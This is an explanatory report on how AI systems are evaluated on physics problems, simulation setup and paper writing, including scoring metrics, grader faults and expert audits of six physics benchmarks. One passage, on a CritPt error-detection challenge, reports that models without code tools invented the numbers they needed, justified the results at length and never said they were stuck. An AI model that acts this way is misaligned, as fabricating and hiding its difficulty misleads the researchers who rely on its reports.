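# Evaluating AI Systems on Scientific Reasoning: Physics Problems, Simulations and Academic Writing

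## What these evaluations measure and how scores are reported

Evaluations of AI on scientific reasoning test whether AI systems can do scientific work correctly. Most are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method so that evaluators can compare systems. The systems run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including mathematics and computer code.

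### Three kinds of task

The simplest kind of task is a physics problem with a definite answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reprints one from PHYBench, a benchmark with problems up to Physics Olympiad level. Three identical balls, each of weight P, lie touching one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a horizontal force of P/(3√2), and the rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 T. Setting the two equal gives T = P/(3√6), about 0.14 P.

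In a simulation task, the system receives a written description of a physical situation and writes code for a numerical solver to run. For MOOSE, an open-source platform for solving equations of heat, flow and stress, that code is an input file listing the region, the unknown quantities, the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions and the material properties. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that MOOSE treats a boundary without an entry in this file as one that lets nothing through. Suppose an engineer wants the pressure of a fluid seeping through a block of rock with several open faces. If the file omits one open face, the solver still runs and returns a smooth pressure field, but for a block with that face sealed.

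The third kind of task is writing a scientific manuscript. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a research paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work provided by one of the paper's authors. One direction was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The system has to run the experiments and submit a new paper with its code and run logs.

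Learned simulators, such as the video models in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) that predict how a scene will move, are a different subject of study because the model itself replaces the solver.

### The system under test

A language model on its own only produces text. To run a calculation or look up a paper, it needs tools, such as a code interpreter or web search. The software that supplies those tools, gives the model instructions and controls when it stops is called a harness. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model together with a harness that gives it access to tools. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used harnesses.

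A score reflects both the model and the tools it was given. On three expert-written benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with tools but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without any, so the differences between Gemini's scores and those of the other two are partly due to tool access.

Two scores for the same model can also differ solely because of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much intermediate working a model writes out before it answers. Many current models do such working, and Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, call them reasoning language models. Chandra and colleagues set reasoning effort to "max" wherever a model offered it. Ansari and colleagues mostly used "high", but used "max" for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 on CritPt, which Epoch AI lists as 71 research-level physics challenges with machine-checkable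 answers. More working costs more money and tends to help on hard problems.

### How answers become scores

The reference solution is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct. The grader, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, decides whether a response is correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, compares the three. Programs are fast and cheap and give reproducible verdicts, but they can reject a valid answer written in a form that nobody foresaw. Human experts are the standard for checking the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used as a grader, or LLM judge, can handle free-form text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and evaluators have to calibrate it against people.

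Programs have done most of the scoring so far. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 81% relied at least partly on an exact match with the reference solution, 17% on an LLM judge and 13% on human ratings.

For open-ended work, evaluators write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are scored separately. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both short answers and rubrics. The answer to each Olympiad problem is a number, an expression or a short phrase. The Research problems, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours, are graded with a ten-point rubric, in which an item might reward writing down a particular equation. A judge model awards the points, and a response needs at least seven to count as a success. Because a response can lose three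 points and still count as solving the problem, "solved" is a looser standard for the Research problems than for the Olympiad ones.

Whatever the grader, a single attempt is weak evidence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same system can solve a problem once and miss it the next time. Evaluators therefore often repeat each question k times and report one of two figures. Mean@k is the average share of correct answers over the k attempts at each question. Pass@k is the share of questions that the system answered correctly in at least one of the k attempts. Suppose a system makes four attempts at each of five questions:

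| Question | Correct attempts | Share correct | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% | yes |
| B | 4 of 4 | 100% | yes |
| C | 2 of 4 | 50% | yes |
| D | 1 of 4 | 25% | yes |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0% | no |
| **All five** | 11 of 20 | **mean@4 = 55%** | **pass@4 = 80%** |

The same twenty attempts also yield pass@k for smaller k. If *c* of *N* attempts at a question were correct, the chance that a random draw of *k* of them contains at least one correct answer is

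$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives as the unbiased estimator. Averaged over the five questions it comes to 55% for one attempt, 67% for two, 75% for three and 80% for four. The system is the same throughout; only the number of tries has grown. A pass@4 and a pass@10 are therefore not comparable, whereas mean@4 and mean@5 estimate the same quantity.

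Mean@k reflects reliability, as Ansari and colleagues also hold, because it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k shows whether the system can produce a correct answer at all, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats it as an optimistic bound. Its usefulness depends on whether the user can check the answers. A physicist who can check an answer quickly, say by substituting it back into an equation, can let the system try four times and keep the answer that works. Without such a check, she has no way to choose among the four answers.

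Mean@k also doesn't show how consistent a system is. A score of 55% could come from a system that always solves the same 55% of the questions, or from one that solves every question about half the time. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a question only if the system solves it in all k attempts; in the example it is 40%. Success in every attempt can be much rarer than success in at least one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of 507 business tasks (not scientific ones) at least once in twenty attempts, but solved only 17.60% all twenty times.

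Some evaluations ask each question only once. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once through their 50 problems to save time and money, and they ask readers to keep the resulting uncertainty in mind. Each problem is worth two percentage points. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### From a score to a competence

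People care about a system's score on a set of questions mainly because of the broader claim it is taken to support, for instance that the system can do theoretical physics. Bean and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a phenomenon such as reasoning, to a task that stands in for it, to a metric that scores the task, and finally to a claim about the phenomenon. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score supports that claim. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarises the account that Samuel Messick put forward in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, in which validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation. In a scientific benchmark, those assumptions concern the question, the reference solution, the grader and the choice of tasks,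 and any of them can be false.

Evaluators call a question well-posed if it states enough to determine exactly one correct answer, up to equivalent forms. In the problem about the balls and the rope, the answer P/(3√6) is right only if the rope carried no tension before the fourth ball was added. The problem doesn't state this assumption, but any physicist would make it. A research-level question can omit an assumption that two experts would fill in differently, and then it has no single correct answer.

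Reference solutions can contain mistakes because people write them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several answers from their best agent as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answers were correct.

The grader was at fault in the rope problem. PHYBench's reference solution is (√6/18)P, which equals P/(3√6). The benchmark's program scores an expression by how closely its form matches the reference, and it gave GPT-5.6-Sol's P/(3√6) a zero. Ansari and colleagues, who found many defective questions in an audit of six physics benchmarks, list this one as a clear case of a correct answer marked wrong. Such faults can change a score substantially. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results.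 A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

How far a sound score generalizes depends on the choice of tasks. Every benchmark samples a much larger set of possible questions, seldom at random. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it is weak evidence of ability with harder numbers. Filtering also skews the sample. Wang and colleagues discarded or reworked questions that OpenAI's internal models already answered, and expect the result to be biased against those models. Chandra and colleagues kept such questions because they wanted problems representative of the field. The same system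 can therefore score low on the first kind of set and high on the second. Even Chandra and colleagues' set leans towards areas such as quantum field theory, where hard calculations with checkable answers are plentiful.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also undermines the inference because a correct answer may come from memory. Evaluators usually guard against this by writing new questions and keeping some of them private. OpenAI released 160 of its more than 700 FrontierScience questions and withholds the rest to detect leaks. In July 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) described a programme that tests models on sequestered data. Leakage remains possible despite these defences. For example, some of the experts who wrote problems for Chandra and colleagues had used AI tools to work out the solutions.

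A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that statistical noise would produce. By that index, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band when the researchers changed how strongly the index depends on the number of questions. The ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same. The highest reachable score can also be below 100%. If a fifth of the reference solutions are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes will score about 80%, and a cluster of excellent systems at 80% looks like a limit of the technology.

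This inference is weak at different points for physics problems and for papers. A physics answer can be checked, and a grader that recognises equivalent forms has little left to judge. The difficulty is in writing the question and its reference solution, which must specify every convention and assumption the answer depends on. The check also covers only the answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a medical-diagnosis test in which a model was 95% accurate while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. Physicists reduce this risk by setting problems whose answers are hard to guess, but they do not remove it.

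Simulation tasks share one difficulty with physics problems and another with academic writing. The request specifies a particular mathematical problem, as in physics, but many different input files can encode it correctly, just as many different texts can meet a writing request. A run that converges shows that the solver solved some system of equations, which may not be the system requested.

A paper has no single correct answer, so its score depends heavily on the rubric and on whoever applies it. Lee and colleagues asked the scientist behind each follow-up direction what conditions an acceptable paper must meet, turned these into rubric items and had an LLM judge check the paper, its code and its logs against them. Some checks are nearly mechanical, such as tracing each number in the paper to a log entry. Others need scientific judgement, because about half of the fifteen directions are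 exploratory and leave the agent to decide which experiment would settle the question.

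## How a physics question is made gradable

A benchmark question has to be clear on its own, without the shared notation and follow-up questions that physicists rely on when they talk to each other, and a program usually marks the answer. A closed-ended question, one with a definite final answer, has to be well-posed, impossible to look up, hard to guess and checkable by machine. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sets out these four requirements in detail, and physicists built CritPt's research-level challenges around them.

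### How questions fail

When a question is ill-posed, the cause is often a simple mistake. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark with the rope problem, gives an example from OlympiadBench, an older collection of competition problems. The question asks how fast air must rise to keep a soap bubble from falling, and lists the quantities the answer may contain. Surface tension is not on the list, but the reference solution contains it, so an answer that follows the instructions cannot match. Qiu and colleagues sampled 36 OlympiadBench physics problems with symbolic answers and found ambiguous wording or wrongly extracted answers in 14.

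A question fails the second requirement if its answer is on the web. CritPt therefore alters published results, applies known methods to new systems, or asks for intermediate steps that papers leave out. It also reports that giving OpenAI's GPT-5 web search on top of a code interpreter raised its score from 10.6% to 12.6%, a gain of between one and two challenges out of 70. That is fair evidence that the model wasn't simply finding the answers online, but the test doesn't show what later models may have seen in training.

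Guessing is a particular problem in physics because so many results are 0, 1/2 or π. In condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, for example, topological numbers are typically integers that stay the same when a material's details change gradually, so very different materials can share one. A model that has read enough papers about such materials can answer "1" without calculating anything, and may well be right. Zhu and colleagues prefer quantities that depend on the details, such as a decimal number to several places, a large integer or a complicated expression. Where they can't avoid a yes/no question, they ask several related ones and give credit only if every answer is correct, so random guessing on four questions would succeed one time in sixteen.

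This remedy can make a question ambiguous, as one CritPt challenge shows. The challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of interacting quantum spins, and asks how many lowest-energy states the system has, how many of them belong to a certain class, and what their energy is to three decimals. A model might guess the two whole numbers, but not the energy. However, the question does not give the formula for the energy, and physicists use two conventions for the spins, with values twice as large in one as in the other. Each term in the formula multiplies two spins, so the two energies differ by a factor of four, as an expert working with Ansari and colleagues pointed out. The number of lowest-energy states is the same under both conventions. Other questions run the same risk because a quantity that depends on the details of a system tends to depend on the conventions too, and the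 question has to state them all.

The last requirement, checkability, means the answer has to be a number, a formula or a piece of code. This rules out questions such as "explain why the gas cools", along with much of what physicists do, including choosing which question to ask.

### Building CritPt

CritPt has 71 challenges, which its contributors compare to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. More than 50 physicists from 30 institutions wrote them, drawing on their own research. Condensed matter is the largest area, with 25 challenges, and 33 challenges span two or more areas. CritPt also splits each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 190. A checkpoint might be one step of a derivation, a special case or a simplified version of the whole problem.

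Each draft typically went back and forth between its author and the coordinators at least three times, and up to ten times for the hardest. Physicists in neighbouring fields then reviewed it, and others rechecked the algebra. The team also looked for ambiguous wording and loopholes by reading models' attempts, but tried to avoid selecting questions because one particular model had failed them. Challenges took over 40 hours of expert work on average. The Kitaev question passed all these checks with its convention missing, probably because specialists tend to fill in such a gap without noticing it.

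One challenge, published with its solution, is about quantum error detection. Four quantum bits jointly store the information of two, which makes some errors detectable. Each two-bit operation in a given circuit fails with probability *p*. The task is to find how faithfully the circuit prepares the intended state after every run with a detected error is discarded. The answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in *p*, with coefficients such as 253952/50625, so it is unlikely to be guessed. The first checkpoint, which ignores error detection, is much easier. Its answer is (1 − 4*p*/5)², which a person can find by hand.

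GPT-5 solved the full challenge in four of five attempts with a code interpreter and in none of five without one. According to the expert's feedback, the models without code made up the numbers they needed and then justified the result at length, and none reported being stuck.

The solutions to the other 70 challenges are private. Developers send answers to a grading server, which accepts only complete sets of 70, allows ten submissions a day per account and returns one overall percentage. If it marked questions individually, a developer could keep trying answers until one passed. But outsiders can't see which answers the server rejected or check the reference solutions, so when Ansari and colleagues audited CritPt, their physicists had to solve the challenges themselves.

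### The first scores

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the best model, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, scored 4.0% without tools and 11.7% with a code interpreter and web search. A revised version gives 5.7% and 12.6%. These are averages over five attempts at each of the 70 private challenges, so 5.7% corresponds to about four challenges. No other model scored above 2%. GPT-5 did better on the checkpoints, scoring 15.3% without tools, but it reached only 20.0% even when given the correct answer to each preceding checkpoint.

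Zhu and colleagues concluded that models were far from reliably solving full research-scale problems, but thought physicists could use them for small, separate subtasks under expert supervision. They also suggested that a benchmark of this kind could remain difficult for a substantial time, even for new generations of models.

In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a company that tests AI models, with 35.7% on the original questions. Fable worked without an agent harness, and the CritPt authors' own server graded its answers. GPT-5 must therefore have failed many challenges that a better model could solve, so bad questions don't fully explain its low score. It is less clear how much of the remaining 64% reflects the limits of today's models, because the best models solve most of the challenges that Ansari and colleagues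 retained after repairs. CritPt's authors have since released a revised version, CritPt v2.

### When two answers are the same

A grader must recognise a correct answer even when it is written in an unfamiliar form. The most rigorous method is symbolic comparison, in which a computer algebra program tries to transform the submitted answer into the reference answer, or to show that their difference is zero. Both CritPt and PHYBench use SymPy, a free Python library for algebra. If the program succeeds, the expressions are equal under the assumptions it was given. If it fails, they may still be equal, because no algorithm can decide equality for every expression built from familiar functions. CritPt adds routines for particular answers that SymPy's standard simplification could not handle.

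PHYBench has SymPy treat every symbol as positive, which speeds up simplification but can make the grader accept a wrong answer. For example, the grader would treat √(*q*²) and *q* as equal, even though they have opposite signs when *q* is a negative charge.

PHYBench also uses edit distance to give partial credit to answers that are not equal to the reference. The program represents each expression as a tree, whose nodes are its numbers, variables and operations. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the reference tree into the model's tree, with a discount for adding or removing a large branch in one piece. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives the relative distance *r*, and the score is

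$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } r=0,\\ 60-100r & \text{if } 0<r<0.6,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Partial credit is meant to distinguish a slip in a coefficient from a complete misunderstanding. Qiu and colleagues estimate that it lets their 500 problems separate models about as well as 1,500 problems marked right or wrong. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a condensed-matter benchmark, extends the method to equations, intervals, matrices and lists of values.

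Edit distance measures how similar two formulas look, which doesn't always match how close they are physically. In one PHYBench problem, the tension in a string is *T* = 2*mg* + 4*mv*₀²/*l*. If a model omits the square and writes 2*mg* + 4*mv*₀/*l*, the second term is no longer a force, so the formula cannot be right for any string. But the answer is missing only two of the tree's roughly fourteen nodes, so it still earns about 46 points. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores physical dimensions and propose adding a unit check.

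The opposite failure occurred in the rope problem. Multiplying the top and bottom of GPT-5.6-Sol's answer by √6 turns it into the reference solution:

$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}=\frac{\sqrt6\,P}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt6}{18}\,P .$$

As written, the two expressions form quite different trees. The reference is a product of P and a fraction, while the model's answer is a fraction with a product in the denominator. Each tree has six nodes, and turning one into the other takes at least four edits, so *r* is at least 0.67 and the score is zero.

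PHYBench's program is meant to prevent this by simplifying both expressions and testing them for equality first. SymPy automatically rewrites P/(3√6) as √6P/18, so the test should have succeeded. Ansari and colleagues record the zero without giving a cause, but the program may plausibly have failed before the comparison. It has to extract the final answer from the response and translate it from LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, into SymPy. Any error in these steps scores zero, so the results don't distinguish an answer the program couldn't read from one with bad physics. Qiu and colleagues attribute errors in these steps to the model's formatting.

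A numerical check is the obvious safeguard. It puts the same values into both expressions and compares the results:

| Expression | P = 1 | P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, P/(3√6) | 0.1361 | 0.2722 |
| Reference, (√6/18)P | 0.1361 | 0.2722 |
| A wrong answer, P²/(3√6) | 0.1361 | 0.5443 |

The first two rows agree, so a person with a calculator could have caught the grader's mistake. A program could have caught it only if it could read the answer. PHYBench's equality test already includes a numerical comparison, but it would not have run if the translation had failed. CritPt reduces this risk by having the model first solve the problem using any approach, then copy its final answer into a Python template that the grader can run.

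The third row shows how a numerical check can go wrong. At P = 1 the square makes no difference, and a grader that tested only that value would accept an answer with the wrong dependence on weight. Several arbitrary values are much safer than one convenient value, but they also have to lie in a range where the candidate answers differ. For CritPt's second error-detection checkpoint, the correct fidelity is

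$$1-\frac{\tfrac{16}{75}p^2}{1-\tfrac{8}{5}p+\tfrac{64}{75}p^2}.$$

Suppose a model ignores the denominator and answers 1 − 16*p*²/75. At an error rate of *p* = 0.001, its answer agrees with the correct one to within one part in a billion. At *p* = 0.1, the correct answer is 0.9975 and the model's is 0.9979. A grader that tried only small error rates would need a very strict tolerance to detect the mistake.

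But a tolerance that is too strict rejects good answers, as CORE-Bench's grader did with 96.12. CritPt leaves these choices to the physicist who wrote the problem. For numerical answers, the physicist sets a tolerance that suits the quantity, while exact results must by default match to 12 significant digits. If a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms, the model submits a Python function, and the grader runs it on test cases with realistic and extreme values. All parts of a multi-part answer must match.

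Algebra alone can't show that two equations are equivalent when the equivalence depends on what the symbols mean. PRISM-Physics, a benchmark of advanced problems, has a question about a diver slowed by drag under water. The reference solution gives the equation of motion in terms of depth, *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*b*(d*x*/d*t*)². GPT-5.6-Sol wrote *m* d*V*/d*t* = −*bV*², which is the same equation because *V* is defined as d*x*/d*t*. The rest of its answer also matched, but the benchmark's rule-based grader rejected it.

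An LLM judge can take into account the question's definition of *V*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies such a judge, an "Equality Checker LLM", for a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a large expert-written test. Ansari and colleagues' audit suggests that judges reject far fewer correct answers than rules do. Rule-based graders had wrongly rejected correct answers to 40 of the 56 PHYBench questions under review and 48 of the 74 from PRISM-Physics. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which uses an LLM judge, the figure was 4 of 98. The comparison is rough because the questions differ.

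One of those four concerned the force between the ends of a polymer chain, which the question described as valid for small separations *x*. The model gave a general formula with an exponential factor, followed by its small-*x* limit. That limit matches the reference solution in magnitude, with a minus sign to indicate attraction. A numerical check of the general formula at a large separation would also have rejected the answer, although a physicist would see at once that it agrees with the reference at small *x*, where the question applies.

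These counts cover only wrongful rejections, because on these benchmarks the auditors checked only answers that the original grader had rejected. A judge that was too generous would therefore have scored very well. Zhu and colleagues avoided LLM judges for CritPt because superficial features such as wording and format can sway them, especially when the material is beyond the judge's own ability. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem, but a program is better than an LLM judge at comparing two long ratios of polynomials because this still takes a calculation.

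## What physicists found when they re-graded the benchmarks

When a benchmark marks an answer wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the grader or the benchmark itself. Someone who knows the physics has to read the question, the reference solution and the response to find out which. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published such a review for six physics benchmarks and found that most of the failures they reviewed were not the model's fault.

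### Model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors

A model error is a wrong answer to a well-posed question whose reference solution is correct. A grader error occurs when the grader marks a correct answer wrong even though the question and reference solution are sound, as happened with the rope tension. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or its reference solution.

One benchmark error comes from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The question concerns four distant stars. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees a 90° angle between stars 1 and 2, and sees star 3 at 135° from each of them. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j.

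In special relativity, switching observers multiplies 1 − cos θ for any pair of stars by one factor for each star in the pair. The products (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) each involve all four stars, so they pick up the same factors. They are equal for the first observer and therefore also for the second, which gives

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}=\frac{1-\cos\theta_{12}}{1-\cos\theta_{23}}=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}}=2-\sqrt2\approx 0.59 .$$

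OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. The reference solution was −√2, which can't be right because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction can be negative. The auditor attributed the error to a slip in the final arithmetic.

In other cases the question is flawed. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. The reference solution is 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't contain enough information.

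Missing assumptions are harder to judge. The auditors counted one as a benchmark error only if the answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it unambiguously from the question. One question in UGPhysics, a collection of undergraduate problems, is whether a particle on a spring could return to equilibrium faster with less friction than the "critical" amount. The reference answer is no, because critical friction gives the fastest decay without overshooting. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes. With less friction, a particle released from rest passes through the equilibrium point after a finite time, whereas with critical friction it only approaches that point. The auditor thought "without overshoot" might have been intended, but the question didn't include that condition.

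The auditors gave each case a single label and checked the question and reference solution before the model's answer. If either was defective, they labeled the case a benchmark error regardless of what the model wrote, so that label doesn't imply that the model was right.

### How the auditors chose their cases

About 40 physicists, mostly faculty and graduate researchers at Yale, reviewed questions from their own subfields. On four of the benchmarks they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed:

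- On HLE-Physics, the model had up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions, with tools only on the fifth. It failed 98 of them every time.
- On PHYBench, it had up to five attempts at each of the 100 questions with public reference solutions, and never earned full marks on 56.
- On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, it had one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen questions. The graders rejected 74 answers on the first and 22 on the second.

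When auditors found a benchmark error in these four sets, they dropped the question.

For the other two benchmarks, the auditors instead reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered them. They reviewed all 50 expert-written questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. They also reviewed 56 of CritPt's 70 private challenges, but had no suitable experts available for the other 14. They repaired defective questions when they could find a defensible way to do so and dropped the rest.

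| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| **All six** | **308** | **19** | **95** | **194** |

Model errors make up 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, but the total combines two kinds of count. Every case in the first four rows is an answer that a grader rejected. The 51 benchmark errors on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark are defective questions, and the model may have received credit on some of them. Grader errors on those two benchmarks are unknown because the auditors did not have the original graders' verdicts on each question. Among the 250 rejected answers, 12 were model errors, or just under 5%.

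### Where the higher scores came from

The auditors then tested the models again on the questions they had kept, using an LLM judge adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose on all six benchmarks. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number of accepted answers, which helps to explain why:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol, score | GPT-5.6-Sol, accepted answers | Claude Fable 5, score |
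|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 | 47.0% → 75.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 | 39.5% → 87.6% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 | 7.5% → 84.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 | 78.3% → 87.8% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 | 53.5% → 85.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 | 28.6% → 78.2% |

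The scores are mean@4, except that the earlier CritPt scores are mean@5 figures from Artificial Analysis.

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol had slightly fewer accepted answers after the audit than before, but its score rose by 31 points because the auditors removed 86 questions. The smaller rise on UGPhysics also came from removing questions.

Re-grading raised the number of accepted answers on PRISM-Physics from 13 to 70, even though there were fewer questions. A lenient LLM judge could also have produced this rise, but the experts themselves found correct answers that the benchmark's program had rejected. In the run they audited, the program had accepted 26 answers and the experts found another 48 correct, which together account for all 74 questions they kept.

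Grader errors had also distorted the ranking of models. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% on PHYBench, ahead of Fable 5 at 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 26.5%, which also had no tools. After the audit, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol slightly ahead. Much of Gemini's original lead probably came from how it wrote its answers.

### The bias from auditing only failures

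The HLE-Physics result is the hardest to interpret. The auditors reviewed only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, not the 104 on which it had received credit. They therefore removed defective questions that the model had failed but kept any on which its answer matched the reference solution. A model can match a wrong reference solution by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by reproducing the answer from its training data.

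This kind of selection can raise a score without any change in ability. Suppose a model gets credit on 100 of 200 questions, and 30 of the credited questions and 30 of the failed ones are defective. Dropping only the 30 defective questions it failed raises its score from 50% to 59% (100 of 170). Dropping all 60 leaves its score at 50% (70 of 140). The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because it is hard to match a wrong reference solution by accident, but its size is unknown without an audit of the accepted answers.

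Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after come from different sets of questions. They reply that the model often reached a correct solution even when the reference solution was wrong, so the excluded questions are not simply ones it couldn't solve. That is true of the four stars. It doesn't apply to a question that lacked a necessary assumption, because such a question had no single correct answer. Their reply also leaves the 104 accepted questions unexamined.

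If the auditors had repaired all 86 defective questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the full set could have ranged from about 45%, if it failed every repaired question, to 88%, if it solved them all.

Fable 5's results are a partial check, because its answers weren't used to choose which questions to audit. Its score rose almost as much as GPT-5.6-Sol's, and its average number of accepted answers fell only from 95 to 88, so it too had received little credit on the 86 removed questions. Wrong reference solutions would produce this pattern, but so would very hard questions. Deciding which explanation is right depends on the auditors' judgement.

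For these four benchmarks, the auditors saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. This saves time, but a plausible derivation can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56 (29%) before settling on a label. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or reference solution and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. The remaining 22 were about whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 had been labeled model errors, such errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 rejected answers (14%). The main finding is therefore not very sensitive to these disagreements, though it could still be wrong if the AI reviews misled both reviewers in the same way.

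### Other audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Other researchers had already found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of experts and its own AI tools. It estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

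The exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), responded with their own check. The revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, puts the rate of expert disagreement at 18% for a similar group of subjects. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Part of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from how many experts must object for a question to be counted as disputed.

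The physics figure is even higher, at 43%. The auditors found 86 defective questions among the 202 in HLE-Physics, and they looked at fewer than half of the set. Physics questions may be more prone to defects than biology questions, since a long derivation offers many chances for a slip or an unstated convention. The Yale auditors may also have been stricter.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, have since tried to correct the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, they found that scores rose substantially after experts corrected it. A corrected version of the coding benchmark SciCode gave a similar result. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, in its overall index of model ability.

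### Stronger evidence from the repaired benchmarks

Repairing a question is more informative than dropping it, because the model can then try the repaired version. CritPt's Kitaev honeycomb question, which left open which of two spin conventions to use, is a simple case. The question sets the strength of every interaction to 1, and the auditor added the missing formula for the energy:

$$H=-\sum_{x\text{ links}}\sigma^x_i\sigma^x_j-\sum_{y\text{ links}}\sigma^y_i\sigma^y_j-\sum_{z\text{ links}}\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j .$$

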